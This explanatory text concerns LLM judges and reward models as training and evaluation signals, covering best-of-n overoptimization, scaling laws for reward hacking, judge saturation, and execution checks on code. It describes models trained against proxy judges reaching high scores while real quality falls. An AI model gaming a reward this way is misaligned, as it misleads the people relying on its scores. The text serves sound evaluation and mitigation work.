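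*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the problem with three possible outputs. In an invented version of that example, a summarizer writes good summaries 49% of the time (true quality 9, judge's score 8), fair ones 49% of the time (quality 5, score 6), and nonsense 2% of the time (quality 1, score 10). The judge's scores correlate with quality at 0.69. The table shows the result of keeping the summary with the highest score.

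| Summaries to choose from | Average score of the chosen one | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 9.7 | 2.1 |

With 100 summaries, there is an 87% chance that at least one is nonsense, and the judge will choose it. The score keeps rising after quality has started to fall. An ordinary validation set of 50 summaries would contain only about one nonsensical summary.

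Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. A reward model is a judge trained on preferences and used to train other models. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so a large reward model stood in for people as the "gold" standard, and smaller ones learned from its preferences. As the researchers optimized answers against a small model, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-*n* selection, it followed

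gold score = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)

where *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the original model would write, and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. The score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). They chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data improved the gold scores.

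For quality to fall, the judge's errors must be concentrated in some kinds of output, like the nonsense in the example. If the judge's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing higher scores would still raise quality, though by less than the scores suggest.

More recent work links the safe amount of optimization to the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of *K* or of log *M*, whichever is smaller. *K* limits how far training may move the model, and *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Doubling the useful *K* therefore requires squaring *M*, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a million. Their experiments also used a large reward model in place of people.

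In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training a legal-reasoning model against a proxy reward lowered its accuracy on 320 test questions by 43 percentage points. Its answers became 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. Early in training, between steps 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 33% while the proxy reward rose.

Not every judge fails this way. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models against several small judges, and every model ended up with nearly the highest possible score from the judge it was trained against. A larger judge's scores showed severe reward hacking, meaning high scores without real improvement, in models trained against judges that didn't reason before scoring, and steady improvement in models trained against judges that did. But the larger judge is also a language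 model and may share some of the smaller judges' weaknesses, so human ratings would be stronger evidence.

A judge can also fail as a training signal by giving too many outputs the same score. Common training methods compare a group of answers to one prompt and learn from the differences in reward. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a judge gave full marks to 573 of 600 samples, so it could hardly favor better reasoning over worse. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures this problem as the share of groups in which every answer gets the same reward.

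Accuracy on a benchmark predicts training results only roughly. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models with low benchmark scores produced worse trained models, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. The team therefore has to check the trained model's own outputs at several points during training, using people or tests that played no part in the reward. If the judge's score keeps rising while the independent score falls, training should stop.

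### Comparing verdicts with execution

Code allows an especially direct independent check because it can be run. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) repeated an evaluation of three models on 421 programming problems. The models were Qwen-2.5-7B and two versions of it trained further, one with rewards from tests and the other with rewards from a judge. Each model wrote 128 answers per problem.

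| Model | Answers that are valid Python | Problems where the judge approved an answer | Problems where an answer passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.6% | 97.2% | 44.2% |
| Trained with tests | 37.0% | 95.3% | 30.2% |
| Trained with a judge | 33.1% | 96.4% | 28.3% |

The share of the judge-trained model's answers that were invalid rose from 0.42% in the first evaluation to 66.9% in the repeat. Most of the invalid answers in the repeat had an extra or mismatched closing bracket. Yet the judge's score for 32 attempts per problem fell only from 96.7% to 94.0%.

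The judge favored working syntax, approving 83% of the valid answers and 61% of the invalid ones. But a problem counts as solved if the judge approves any of the attempts, and with 128 attempts at least one approval is almost certain. The judge's scores for the original and judge-trained models differed by 16 points with a single attempt and by 0.7 points with 128.

This isn't evidence of reward hacking, because the model trained with tests was damaged just as badly. Fetanat could not find the cause, which may be a fault in loading the two trained models. The test results also make the judge look worse than it is. Many problems omitted the function name their tests required, and supplying the names raised the original model's success on those problems from 12% to 79%.

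The syntax results don't have that weakness. Fetanat recommends reporting the share of answers that are valid code next to every judge-based score. This check takes almost no extra work, though valid code can still be wrong. Similar checks exist for other kinds of output, such as whether the quotations in a summary appear in the source document.

### Wording the conclusions

A high AUC against unrelated documents shows that the judge separates matched from unrelated pairs, a result that anyone can repeat. It doesn't support the claim that the judge measures quality, because it isn't evidence that the judge avoids shortcuts, can rank correctly paired artifacts, or gives scores that mean the same thing for every system.

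| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of 0.96 against summaries of unrelated documents | "The judge separates matched from unrelated pairs" | "The judge measures quality" |
| Recovery of 21% among four answers | "Using the judge gave about a fifth of the possible gain over a random choice" | "The judge picks the best answer" |
| An uncorrected difference of 8 points | "The judge flagged more of B's summaries" | "B is less faithful" |
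| A score that rose during training | "The model now scores higher with the judge that trained it" | "Training improved the summaries" |

A report should also give the judge's exact model version and prompt, the kind of mismatch, and the uses that nobody has tested. With invented numbers, it might read:

We tested the judge on 300 insurance reports that we had not used to write its prompt. It separated the reports' own summaries from summaries of unrelated reports (AUC 0.96, 95% interval 0.94 to 0.98). It did less well when the mismatched summaries came from reports on the same type of claim (0.81, 0.78 to 0.84). A program that counts shared words scored 0.95 on the first comparison and 0.62 on the second. Among correctly paired summaries, the judge's scores correlated at 0.35 (0.25 to 0.45) with the average ratings of three claims adjusters. We use the judge only to flag summaries that may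 belong to a different report, and a person checks every flag. We have not tested whether it can choose between summaries of one report, compare summarization systems or serve as a training reward.
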